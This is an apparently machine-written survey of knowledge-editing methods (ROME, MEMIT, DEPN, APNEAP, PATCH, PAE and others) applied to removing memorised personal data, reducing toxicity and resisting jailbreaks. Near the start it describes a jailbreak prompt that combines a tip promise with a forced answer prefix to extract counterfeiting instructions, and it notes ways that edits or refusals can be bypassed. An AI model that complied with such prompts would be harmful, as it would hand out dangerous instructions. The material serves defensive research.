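# Knowledge editing as a safety tool: removing personal data, resisting jailbreaks and reducing toxicity in language models

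## What is knowledge editing, and why use it to make a model safer?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, is a family of techniques that change what a trained language model outputs on chosen inputs while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. Researchers developed it to correct facts, because some of what a model learns from its training text is wrong or goes out of date, and retraining the model to change one fact is far too expensive. An editing method alters a small share of the model's parameters (its weights) or attaches a small memory to the model. For example, an edit can make a model that placed the Space Needle in Seattle place it in Paris. Researchers use deliberately false edits like this as a standard test because the model initially gives the new answer a low probability.

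Since about 2022, researchers have tried the same techniques on three safety problems. The first is privacy. If the training text included a web page with a private person's email address, a stranger might type the person's name and "can be reached at", and the model might complete the sentence with the address. The second is toxic language. A user might type the harmless opening "My new neighbours are", and the model might continue with an insult about their religion. The third is the jailbreak, a prompt built to make a safety-trained model answer a request it should refuse. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to counterfeit money, promises a ten-dollar tip and ends with the first words of the answer, "Step 1, I will". A safety-trained model will usually refuse the question on its own but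 may comply with this version.

Developers already have tools for these problems. The cleanest way to remove the email address would be to delete the web page from the training data and retrain the model. People request such deletions under a "right to be forgotten", which *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces to European and Californian privacy law. But the requests come one at a time, and nobody retrains a large model for each one.

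Safety fine-tuning is cheaper. The developer briefly continues training the model on examples of good refusals, or on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. This works well on plainly worded harmful questions but less well on jailbreaks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning may only suppress the activity of the parameters that produce harmful text, so a clever prompt can reactivate them. In *DELMAN*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) add that once a model is in use, the developer has few labelled attacks to train on, because attackers are a small minority of users, and new attacks keep appearing. Both teams were presenting their own editing methods, so their criticism of fine-tuning is partly an argument for those methods.

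Output filters inspect a model's answers and block those that look harmful, but they don't change the model itself. A user with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, so the filter still applies. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, which means they hold the weights, can inspect the internal states, and can run the model without the filter. The main attraction of editing as a safety tool is that it changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the edited model gets the change too. Editing also requires white-box access, so an outside researcher cannot edit a model that a company offers only through an interface.

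### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Most editing methods target the MLP, or feed-forward part, of the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Each layer adds to this vector twice. First, attention adds information from earlier tokens. Then the MLP processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. Within the MLP, one matrix expands the vector, a simple non-linear function transforms it, and a second matrix, W, returns it to its original size.

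The editing literature treats W as a memory. The vector that enters W is a key k, the vector that leaves it is a value v, and the layer looks up the value by computing v = Wk. The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Mor Geva and colleagues conjectured that each unit in the expanded layer has a key matching some pattern in the text and a value favouring the tokens that tend to follow it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues instead treated the key as the whole pattern of activity entering W, across all the units, so an editor does not have to find a single neuron that holds a fact.

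Their evidence came from an experiment they named causal tracing. They ran a model on a factual prompt about the Space Needle, for example, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position the MLP contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. So a good part of the recall of a fact seems to pass through the middle MLP layers as the model reads the end of the name. The results don't support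 a stronger claim, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the idea that an MLP layer works as a memory as one interpretation.

### ROME, MEMIT and the price of a strong edit

If W is a memory, changing a fact means writing a new key-value pair into it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues built on their tracing results, writes one fact at a time. It gets the key by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random prefixes and averaging the activity entering W at the name's last token. It gets the value by searching for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". A formula then gives the change to W that maps the key exactly to the value while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

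MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads each over several layers (six of them in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). With so many facts it gives up on an exact fit. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two: ROME imposes the new pair as a strict condition, whereas MEMIT minimises the squared error over new and old pairs together. For a single layer the answer is

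ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the new keys as columns. R is the gap between the values the editor wants and the values the layer gives now. C summarises the keys already in use. Nobody has a list of those keys, so MEMIT estimates C from a sample of ordinary text and multiplies it by a weight the editor chooses. A larger C makes the edit smaller.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the formula works. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged, and suppose the editor wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The gap R is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). K Kᵀ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so C + K Kᵀ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and its inverse has 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal. Multiplying R Kᵀ by this inverse gives a ΔW with rows (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the new W has rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1).

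The edited key now returns (0.5, 0.5), which is only halfway to the intended value, because the formula gives the old keys as much weight as the new one. The key (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the edited key, still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which points partly in the same direction as the edited key, now returns (0.3, 1.1) instead of (0.6, 0.8), even though the edit was not meant to change it.

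If a halfway edit is too weak, an editor can shrink C to strengthen it. The table shows the results for several weights, with ROME's exact fit in the last row.

| Weight on existing keys | Edited key (1, 0) returns | Overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) returns |
|---|---|---|
| C = 4 × identity | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.48, 0.92) |
| C = identity | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.1) |
| C = 0.25 × identity | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.12, 1.28) |
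| Exact fit (ROME) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |

In every row the overlapping key moves 0.6 times as far as the edited one, so no setting of C in this example strengthens the edit without proportionally increasing the side effect. This movement is desirable if the overlapping key comes from another wording of the same question, but it damages a correct fact if the key comes from a different person with a similar name.

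### Success, generalisation and locality

Researchers score an edit on three measures. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues explain them with an edit that makes a model say that the basketball player Michael Jordan plays baseball. Success, which many papers call "efficacy", means that the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation means that it also gives that answer when someone rephrases the question. Locality, or "specificity", means that it still says Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play basketball. Careful testers also read what the model writes, since a model that answers "baseball baseball baseball" would pass on success.

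On CounterFact, a collection of about 22,000 false statements made for this purpose, an edit succeeds if it makes the new answer more probable than the true one, so a partial edit can pass. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on success, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on locality, compared with 83.5% on locality for the unedited model. ROME, which had to make the same edits one after another, scored about 50% on all three, no better than chance. With only a handful of edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but was slightly less local. The MEMIT paper attributes the better generalisation to ROME's exact fit. The toy example shows the same pattern.

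Locality scores depend heavily on which questions the tester asks. The older zsRE benchmark checks one unrelated fact drawn at random, and every method that the ROME paper tried scored within about a point of the unedited GPT-2 XL on it. CounterFact tests facts about close neighbours of the edited subject. On those questions, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered locality from 78.1% to 40.4%, damage that zsRE had missed. Any claim that a safety edit "preserves general performance" is suspect for the same reason until we know what the testers measured.

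### How AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge

MEMIT makes a trade-off between preserving old knowledge and adding new knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid this trade-off by confining the edit to directions that existing keys do not use. If K₀ is the matrix of keys to protect, AlphaEdit computes a projection matrix P such that ΔW P K₀ = 0 for any change ΔW. Adding ΔW P to the weights then leaves the output for every protected key unchanged, however large the edit. P depends only on K₀, so AlphaEdit computes it once and reuses it.

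In the two-dimensional example, protecting only (0, 1) leaves the direction (1, 0) free, and an edit in that direction can be any size. Protecting (0.6, 0.8) as well leaves no free direction, because the two keys together span the plane, so the projection reduces every edit to zero. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for edits, but still a limited amount. The free directions are also approximate, because Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and count a direction as free when the sampled keys have almost no component along it.

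After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% success, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's locality fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which is better than MEMIT's 51.6% but still a large loss for a method with a proof of preservation. The proof covers the sampled keys but not those of the edited subject's neighbours, which probably overlap with the edited keys much as the vector (0.6, 0.8) does with (1, 0).

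Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiments and got nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, success fell to 48–49% in all four models they tested, and they suspect that the free directions had run out. GPT-J's success rate was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, which they cannot explain and which may be an artefact of the evaluation. The method worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers are built somewhat differently. Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models often wrote incoherent text although their probability scores looked normal, and the researchers could not determine whether the editing or the published code was the cause.

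They also ran XSTest, a set of prompts that checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound alarming. Llama 3's performance held steady up to about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. None of those edits concerned safety, so a developer who edits a model to keep its facts up to date could unintentionally weaken its refusals.

### Other ways to edit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods. They find the layers tied to a behaviour and use a formula to change only those layers. A simpler method is to train one layer on the new fact in the ordinary way. FT-L does this with a cap on how far any single weight may move. FT-M, a later variant, also trains one layer but masks out the prompt and computes the error only on the tokens of the target answer. The cap in FT-L improves locality at the expense of generalisation. On GPT-2 XL, locality was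 70.3% with the cap and 40.4% without it, but generalisation fell from 87.9% to 48.7%, meaning the model had learned the sentence more than the fact. ROME scored 96.4% on generalisation and 75.4% on locality in the same test.

MEND trains a small auxiliary network to edit the model. Training the model on a single example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight, and the auxiliary network turns that gradient into a more precise change. Training the auxiliary network takes time, but the edits afterwards are fast. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that MEND edited ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in under 7 seconds, compared with almost 170 for MEMIT. But MEND works poorly when there are many edits. In the MEMIT paper's tests on GPT-J, it did well with one edit, declined quickly by the sixth and had lost all effect before the thousandth.

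GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and add a memory, which the model uses when a query relates to an edit. GRACE stores its edits in a codebook of keys and values, while WISE stores them in an extra set of parameters. Both are designed for long series of edits. Their weakness as safety tools is that someone with white-box access can detach the memory and run the original model. This hardly matters when an edit updates the name of a prime minister, but it is a serious problem when the edit is meant to remove a private email address.

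### Editing, unlearning and steering

Unlearning has a different goal. According to Li and colleagues, an edit must make the model give a particular new answer, while unlearning only requires it to stop giving the old one, ideally as if it had never seen the data. They treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is some form of "I don't know". Whether such an edit deletes the information or only hides it is a separate question.

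Steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds a vector to the hidden states while the model is running, to push its output towards, for example, politeness or refusal. Whoever runs the model has to apply the vector every time, and can turn it up, down or off. ROME and MEMIT use much the same kind of intervention temporarily, while searching for the right value vector. They overwrite an internal state, check the model's output, and adjust. They are editing methods because they then write the result into W and remove the intervention.

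### A fact has a subject, and harmful intent does not

ROME and MEMIT both start from a fact with three parts: a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an object (basketball). They take the key from the last token of the subject's name, so without a subject there is no obvious place to read a key from.

Personal data fits the subject-relation-object format quite well. The person is the subject, "has the email address" is the relation and the address is the object. These edits work in only one direction, though. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. By the same logic, an edit that stops a model from giving the address for a name may leave it able to give the name for the address.

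Abusive language and harmful intent do not fit edits that attach a new answer to a specific subject. The opening "My new neighbours are" contains no name or word to which an editor could attach a better answer, and it has thousands of innocent continuations. A jailbreak prompt may run over several sentences of role-play, flattery and instructions that are harmful only when read together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for not tying edits to a subject. Their method, DINM, finds the layer where the hidden states of a safe and an unsafe answer differ most, then trains that layer's second MLP matrix for a few steps.

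DELMAN stays closer to the original method. It keeps MEMIT's formula but puts a harmful word such as "bomb" in place of the subject, so that the word itself leads to a refusal. This brings back the problem of the overlapping key, since someone writing a history essay might also ask what a bomb is. DELMAN therefore penalizes any change in how the model answers "What is a bomb?"

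## Can personal data be removed by switching off the neurons that carry it?

The simplest way to edit out personal data is to find the neurons (single units in the MLP layers) that contribute most to a private string, such as a phone number, and switch them off, without writing a new answer into the model. A neuron is one entry in the key k, and switching it off sets that entry to zero. Deleting the matching column of W has the same effect, so a developer can store the change in the weights. But the neuron then stays off for every input, including text unrelated to the person. The method therefore assumes that a few neurons carry the private data and do little else.

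### How DEPN finds and removes neurons

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, introduced this approach. DEPN first scores each neuron's contribution to one private string:

score = (β / m) × Σⱼ ∂P(Y | X, a = jβ/m) / ∂a, for j = 1 to m

Y is the private string, X is the text around it, a is the neuron's activation, β is the value that activation normally takes, and m is 20. Suppose a neuron normally has an activation of 2, and the model gives the phone number a probability of 0.30. DEPN sets the activation to 0.1, then 0.2, and so on up to 2. At each step it computes the gradient, which is how fast the probability changes with the activation. The score is the average gradient multiplied by 2, which approximates the difference between the probability with the neuron on and with it off. If the probability with it off would be 0.05, the score is about 0.25.

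Earlier methods of this kind could score neurons for only one token at a time, so DEPN adds up each neuron's contributions over all the tokens in a name or number. To remove several strings at once, it finds the highest-scoring neurons for each string and sets the activations of those that recur across the most strings to zero. Because the formula varies one neuron at a time, it can miss neurons that duplicate each other's role. If either of two neurons can produce the number alone, switching off one changes little, so both get low scores.

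Wu and colleagues tested DEPN on BERT-base, an older language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They trained it on the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages that a US regulator released while investigating the company. They tried to remove 20 phone numbers, 20 names and 100 other sentences. For the phone numbers, they switched off 200 neurons, about half a percent of those in the model's MLP layers.

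Leakage of phone numbers is measured by exposure. An attacker could list every possible number, starting with the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Exposure is log₂ of the length of the list minus log₂ of the true number's place on it, so each point lost doubles the guesses the attacker needs. DEPN lowered average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which means about 60 times as many guesses. In a BERT that had not been trained on the emails, exposure was 1.58, so the attacker would still need only about 1/300 as many guesses with the edited model as with that one.

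DEPN was less effective on names. Wu and colleagues measured these by mean reciprocal rank, which rises as each part of the name gets closer to the top of the model's predictions. The score fell from 1.21 to 1.15, compared with 0.87 for the BERT not trained on the emails. For whole sentences they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity on the private sentences rose from 2.30 to 3.67, still far below the 10.05 of the BERT not trained on the emails.

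The edit raised perplexity on other Enron emails only from 3.07 to 3.11 and took less than 5% of the training time. Differentially private training, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, brought exposure down to 3.12. But it took 81% longer than ordinary training and raised perplexity to 5.43.

A control experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the explanation for these results. When Wu and colleagues switched off the same number of neurons at random, exposure still fell from 15.54 to 12.48, more than half the drop achieved with the neurons DEPN chose. Perplexity did not rise. Almost any disturbance may make it harder for a model to recall an exact string of digits.

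The neurons that DEPN chose also seem to depend on the wording of the prompt. The numbers in this test followed the phrase "Contact me at" in the training data, and with that prompt the edit lowered exposure from 12.52 to 9.77. With "You can call me at", exposure fell from 13.04 to 12.84. That fall of 0.2 points means an attacker needs only about 15% more guesses, though Wu and colleagues call the method robust because exposure fell for every prompt they tried.

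The method also does not scale well. Wu and colleagues switched off 2,000 neurons to try to remove 1,000 phone numbers. This took nearly 18 hours and raised perplexity to 3.81, but lowered average exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03. They conclude that DEPN suits a small number of leaks.

### The privacy seesaw

This kind of edit can also make other people's data easier to extract. In *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails, which contain 27,450 instances of phone numbers. They counted 93 numbers as memorised because their exposure was above 15. For a ten-digit number, exposure above 15 means that it is among the first 300,000 or so of ten billion guesses, so the model would not necessarily write out a "memorised" number. Since a developer usually notices only the worst leaks, the researchers ran DEPN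 on just the 22 numbers with exposure above 20.

Exposure fell for 20 of the 22 and rose for none. Among all 93 memorised numbers, it fell for 83 and rose for six (six is the figure in the paper's table; its text has three). Among the other 27,357, it rose for 977, so the owners of those numbers lost some privacy because the developer protected somebody else's. Wu, Dong and colleagues call this the privacy seesaw. The counts give only the direction of each change, so many of the increases may be tiny, and average exposure in the largest group fell slightly.

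They trace the seesaw to two causes. One is that the 22 numbers are a poor sample of all the private data. When they used all 93 to choose the neurons, exposure rose for none of the 93, though it still rose for 842 of the others. The other cause is that DEPN cannot switch off enough neurons without damaging the model.

Their own method, APNEAP, tackles both problems. It asks GPT-4 to write imitations of the private texts, which gives the search more examples to work from. It then scores the neurons as DEPN does and keeps those that score at least 10% of the maximum on at least half of the texts. Instead of switching these neurons off, it shifts their activity. To find the shift, it runs the model on each private text and on a copy with a dummy number, such as 000-0000-000, and averages the difference in activity. While the model is running, it then moves the neurons by ten times that difference.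 (The published formula adds "private minus dummy", which would push the activity the wrong way, so it probably lacks a minus sign.)

This is steering rather than editing, but because the shift is the same for every input, a developer could write it into the layer's bias, a constant the layer adds to its output.

The table compares the two treatments on the 93 memorised numbers. The unedited model had a perplexity of 8.83.

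| Neurons changed | Switched off: perplexity | Exposure | Numbers with higher exposure | Shifted: perplexity | Exposure | Numbers with higher exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+ | 8.75 | 15.92 | 36 | – | – | – |
| 200+ | 9.61 | 14.26 | 20 | – | – | – |
| 400+ | 9.87 | 11.85 | 6 | 9.92 | 9.23 | 3 |
| 2,500+ | 16.74 | 8.18 | 0 | 10.20 | 2.71 | 0 |

Switching off 2,500 neurons stops the seesaw among these phone numbers but nearly doubles the model's perplexity. Shifting 2,500 neurons instead does far less harm and brings exposure below 3.44, the level in a GPT-2 that Wu, Dong and colleagues retrained without any private data. That model never saw the numbers, so the lower exposure suggests that the shift suppresses phone numbers in general, whether or not the model had memorised them.

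In the paper's main comparison, which uses the full method including the GPT-4 texts, APNEAP has an exposure of 9.23 and a perplexity of 8.92. That perplexity is one point better than the 9.92 in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If 9.92 is right, APNEAP has no advantage in perplexity over DEPN at this size of edit. On email addresses, APNEAP lowered mean reciprocal rank from 88 to 72, compared with 39 for the retrained model, so the paper's claim that it can match retraining looks too strong. Most of the improvement over DEPN came from the shift, since the GPT-4 texts alone lowered exposure only from 11.85 to 11.72. With both parts, exposure did not rise for any of the 93 memorised numbers, but that result does not cover the 27,357 others, where DEPN's side effects were most common.

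The direction of APNEAP's shift may matter less than the method's design implies. *SEA privacy* (2025), a student project at Yale, compared the computed shift with random noise on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The computed shift lowered mean reciprocal rank by 43.2%, and the noise lowered it by 42.9%. The students took this as a sign that finding the right neurons matters more than pushing them in the right direction. Establishing that would also require adding noise to randomly chosen neurons, because random neurons did well in the DEPN control.

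### Neurons with more than one job

A neuron can contribute a great deal to a model producing a phone number without being specific to that number. An active neuron adds an output vector to the hidden state, and that vector can encode several unrelated features, which researchers call superposition. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* criticises methods that switch neurons off because they discard every feature in the vector. It proposes changing the output vectors slightly instead, so that they favour a distracting continuation over the memorised one. This is closer to REVS, PAE and PME, which overwrite private data in the weights.

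Scores like DEPN's have a related weakness. A neuron that responds to the phrase "Contact me at" and a neuron that stores the number after it will both raise that number's probability. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) argues that a score based on the probability of the private tokens cannot distinguish these neurons without a reference model that never saw the data. Its method, JEPA-PRUNE, trains a reference model on versions of the texts without personal data and uses it to decide which neurons to remove from the private model. The argument fits DEPN's results with different prompts. If many of its 200 neurons responded to the familiar phrase, removing them would protect the number only when an attacker used that phrase.

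DEPN also found most of its neurons in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, which is surprising because causal tracing in GPT-2 XL linked the recall of facts to the middle layers. The two models differ considerably, but neurons so close to the output may help to produce digits or names of any kind. For ordinary facts, *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that the robustness of an edit depends strongly on whether researchers choose the components to change by their effect on the output or by their role in looking up the fact. DEPN and APNEAP both choose neurons by their effect on the output.

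### PATCH and the alternatives to editing

A neuron or attention head that does several jobs may use different connections for each. *PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections (edges) between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Cutting an edge stops one component's output from reaching another but leaves both connected to the rest of the model.

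Hughes and colleagues trained six models, with between 117 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They studied three types of personal data: names, locations and race, which includes nationality. For each type, they took 1,000 passages and made an altered copy of each, for example by changing the place of an appellant's arrest from Berlin to New York. They scored every edge by how strongly it responded to the change and how much it helped the model predict the original detail. PATCH takes the top 5% or 1% of edges for each type and sets those that appear on all three lists to zero or to their average value.

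To measure leakage, the researchers had each model generate 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and searched these for personal data from the judgments. They excluded anything the model already produced before it was trained on the judgments. Recall is the share of the personal data in the training set that appeared in the output. Precision is the share of the personal data in the output that came from the training set. This simulates an attacker with black-box access who collects whatever personal data the model outputs. An attacker who already knows a name and asks for that person's details might extract more.

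They compared PATCH with APNEAP and with differentially private training at three settings of ε, which limits how much one training record can change the probability of any output. Apart from a small allowance for failure, the probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 55 at ε = 4 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore weak, though protection in practice can be much better.

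| Defence | GPT-2 Medium: perplexity | Recall | GPT-2 Large: perplexity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.72 | 7.0% | 9.14 | 10.9% |
| APNEAP | 8.76 | 4.5% | 9.63 | 7.1% |
| Private training, ε = 8 | 14.91 | 6.1% | 12.00 | 5.4% |
| Private training, ε = 4 | 15.90 | 1.0% | 12.69 | 2.8% |
| Private training, ε = 1 | 16.40 | 3.0% | 14.97 | 2.0% |
| PATCH | about 10 | 1.2% | at most 10.1 | about 1.8% |

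On these two models, PATCH leaves about as little leakage as strict private training and raises perplexity much less. The exact size of its benefit is uncertain, because the paper reports a cut in recall of up to 65% in its abstract but 80–86% in its results section. Precision also fell, by 40–90%, so a smaller share of the names that the edited models wrote were real. This suggests that recall did not fall only because the models wrote fewer names.

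Private training raises perplexity much more on some models than on others. On Llama-3.2-1B, ε = 8 lowered recall from 2.9% to 0.5% but nearly doubled perplexity, from 8.13 to 15.66, and at ε = 1 perplexity reached 42. On Qwen3-1.7B, ε = 8 lowered recall from 5.2% to 0.8% and raised perplexity only from 11.89 to 12.15. With a model like Qwen3-1.7B, a developer who knows in advance that the training text is sensitive has little reason to prefer an edit. APNEAP kept perplexity close to the original on every model for which Hughes and colleagues report it, but it did not reduce recall on Llama.

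Scrubbing, the remaining alternative, removes personal data from the text before training. Hughes and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find names, locations and mentions of race in the judgments, and replaced each one it found with a mask. The developer then has to train the model again, which took Wu, Dong and colleagues 68 hours for their GPT-2, compared with 0.7 hours for removing phone numbers with APNEAP. The tagger is only about 86% accurate, and the rest of a passage can still reveal who it is about. Because Hughes and colleagues used the same tagger to identify leaks, any name it missed could stay in the training text and later leak without being counted.

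A developer can also combine PATCH with private training. On GPT-2 Small, the combination brought recall below 0.5% but raised perplexity to 19.5, from 10.3 for the undefended model. On GPT-2 Large, recall fell to about 1% but precision rose to about 80%, twice that of the undefended model, so the model leaked less but an attacker could trust most of what it leaked. The combination also weakens the formal guarantee, because ε does not account for the use of private data in the search for circuits. Hughes and colleagues recommend running the search on separate data if the guarantee matters.

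Their circuits provide some direct evidence on whether private data is separable. The circuits for any two types of personal data shared 54–96% of their important attention heads but only 23–50% of their important edges. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the seesaw, since editing a shared component to protect one type of data can disturb another. The evidence concerns attention heads, though, while DEPN and APNEAP edit MLP neurons. It is also surprising that PATCH works so well by cutting only the shared edges if each type of data mostly has its own. The shared edges may do something more general, such as copying specific details.

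### Neural Gate teaches refusal

A model can reveal private data that isn't stored in its weights. If a user uploads a photograph of someone's passport and asks for the number, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) can read it from the picture. *Neural Gate* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits such models to refuse these requests. The method doesn't remove any data, and the only idea it takes from neuron editing is to choose carefully what to change.

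Cao and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about the same object, one harmless and one sensitive, such as a passport's type and its number. For each pair, they searched for multipliers that would make the model refuse the sensitive question but still answer the harmless one. They applied one multiplier to each dimension of the hidden state at the words naming the object. The researchers call these dimensions neurons, but these are not the MLP units that DEPN switches off. They counted a dimension as active for a pair if its multiplier turned negative, which reverses that dimension's effect.

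Between 20% and 40% of the dimensions were never active, and fewer than 10% were active in more than 30% of the pairs. So even for a narrow category such as passports, most of the relevant dimensions changed with the question.

Neural Gate trains one layer's MLP weights to refuse the sensitive questions. At the words naming the object, only the consistent dimensions influence the update, but the rest of the prompt influences it without restriction, so the edit is less narrow than the method's name implies. Cao and colleagues scored each model by averaging its refusal rate on sensitive questions with its answer rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores 0.5. Neural Gate raised LLaVA's score from 0.51 to 0.96 and MiniGPT's from 0.56 to 0.94. DINM, which also trains one layer but does not filter dimensions, reached 0.94 and 0.93.

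The filter made more difference on unfamiliar questions. On a separate benchmark, MLLMGuard, MiniGPT refused 84% of privacy-related questions with the filter and 61% without it. LLaVA improved less, refusing 75% with the filter and 72% without it. The edited models' average scores on general tasks were not meaningfully lower than those of the unedited models. A simple keyword blocklist drawn from the training questions refused only 17%, so the edited models had learned more than a list of words. But they generalised unevenly. In Cao and colleagues' examples, an edited model refused a question about trade secrets, which the training had not covered, but answered one about drones. The edited models can still read the passport number, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still obtain it.

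## Can a memorised email address or phone number be overwritten in the weights?

DEPN and PATCH remove neurons or connections without replacing them. The other approach is to overwrite the private data with something harmless, much as ROME and MEMIT replace one sport with another in the Michael Jordan example. How well this works depends on how the model stores the data.

A model may give an email address in answer to many differently worded questions, as it would a fact. Or it may only reproduce the address as part of a passage from its training text, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. By the usual definition, a model has memorised a private string t if it outputs t exactly when given some prompt p copied from the training text just before t.

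A model can reproduce many more email addresses when prompted with its training text than when given a short prompt naming the person. Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-J in *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing*. GPT-J's training data, a large public collection called the Pile, includes the Enron emails. They prompted the model with 3,238 passages from the emails, each ending just before an address. GPT-J completed 537 addresses correctly when given 200 tokens of the original text, and 353 when given 50 tokens. They also tried four short prompts that named the person but did not come from the training text. The best of these produced 68 correct addresses and the worst only two. Some of the 68 may be guesses, since company addresses tend to follow a pattern.

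An editor has to compute the key from text. The short prompt "The mail address of Quillon Varga is" produces one key, and the end of a long email thread produces another. An edit with MEMIT's formula changes the model's output for other keys only to the extent that they overlap with the edited one. An edit built on the short prompt could therefore succeed on that prompt and still leave the address exposed to anyone who has the thread.

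### PAE breaks the link between a name and an address

Private Association Editing (PAE), proposed by Venditti and colleagues, first runs the attack described above to find which addresses leak. For each leak, it fills in a "card" with the person's name, the private address, an anonymous replacement and a prompt. The prompt is "The mail address of {name} is" on an implicit card and "Generate the email of {name}:" on an explicit one. PAE then computes keys and new values from the cards and applies MEMIT's formula to all of them at once.

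It makes one change to the formula, which is to multiply the change in each value by

‖v‖ / (‖v\* − v‖ + ‖v‖)

Here v is the layer's current value, v\* is the new one, and the bars mean length. PAE halves a change that is as long as the current value, and keeps a quarter of a change three times as long. The reduced change is therefore always shorter than the current value, which should limit the damage from editing hundreds of people at once.

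The table shows how many addresses GPT-J leaked before and after the edits.

| Edit | 50 tokens of training text | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | Best name-only prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 476 | 537 | 68 |
| MEMIT, implicit cards | 203 | 301 | 368 | 48 |
| PAE, implicit cards | 173 | 256 | 325 | 46 |
| PAE, explicit cards | 191 | 276 | 335 | 35 |

With implicit cards, PAE stopped 51% of the leaks to 50-token prompts but only 39% of the leaks to 200-token prompts. It therefore protects least against an attacker who knows the most of the original text, as one would expect if the edit's key comes from a short sentence. The paper claims that PAE works best against the longest prompts, but it counts the 60.52% of addresses that still leaked (325 of 537) as "anonymised". PAE also did not fully break the link between name and address, since the best name-only prompt still extracted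 46 addresses.

The edit did little harm to the model's other abilities. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-J scored 60% before the edit and 60.5% after it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning and a version of ROME reduced the score to zero. Venditti and colleagues also edited the model in successive batches of 8 to 480 addresses and found about the same leakage as with a single batch. That is encouraging for stability, although the model still leaked most of the addresses when given 200-token prompts.

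### PME edits the memorised passage

The same group in Rome then built edits from the memorised text. Their method, *Private Memorization Editing* (PME; Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025), feeds the model the 200 tokens that came before the private string in training. It then searches for an altered last-layer hidden state that makes the model output a dummy such as "mail@domain.com" or "phone_number".

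PME then has to spread this change over the layers. MEMIT edits a few layers that the editor has chosen in advance. PME edits all of them, and uses one extra run of the model to estimate how much each layer contributes to each private string:

wₗ = (xₗ · x_L) / Σᵢ (xᵢ · x_L), for i = 1 to L − 1

L is the number of layers, x_L is the final hidden state before the edit, and xₗ is the running total of the MLP outputs up to layer l. A layer gets a large weight if the total at that point already points towards the final state, so later layers tend to get larger weights. The new value for layer l is wₗx\*, and the key is the input to W at the last token of the passage. MEMIT's formula then gives the change to W.

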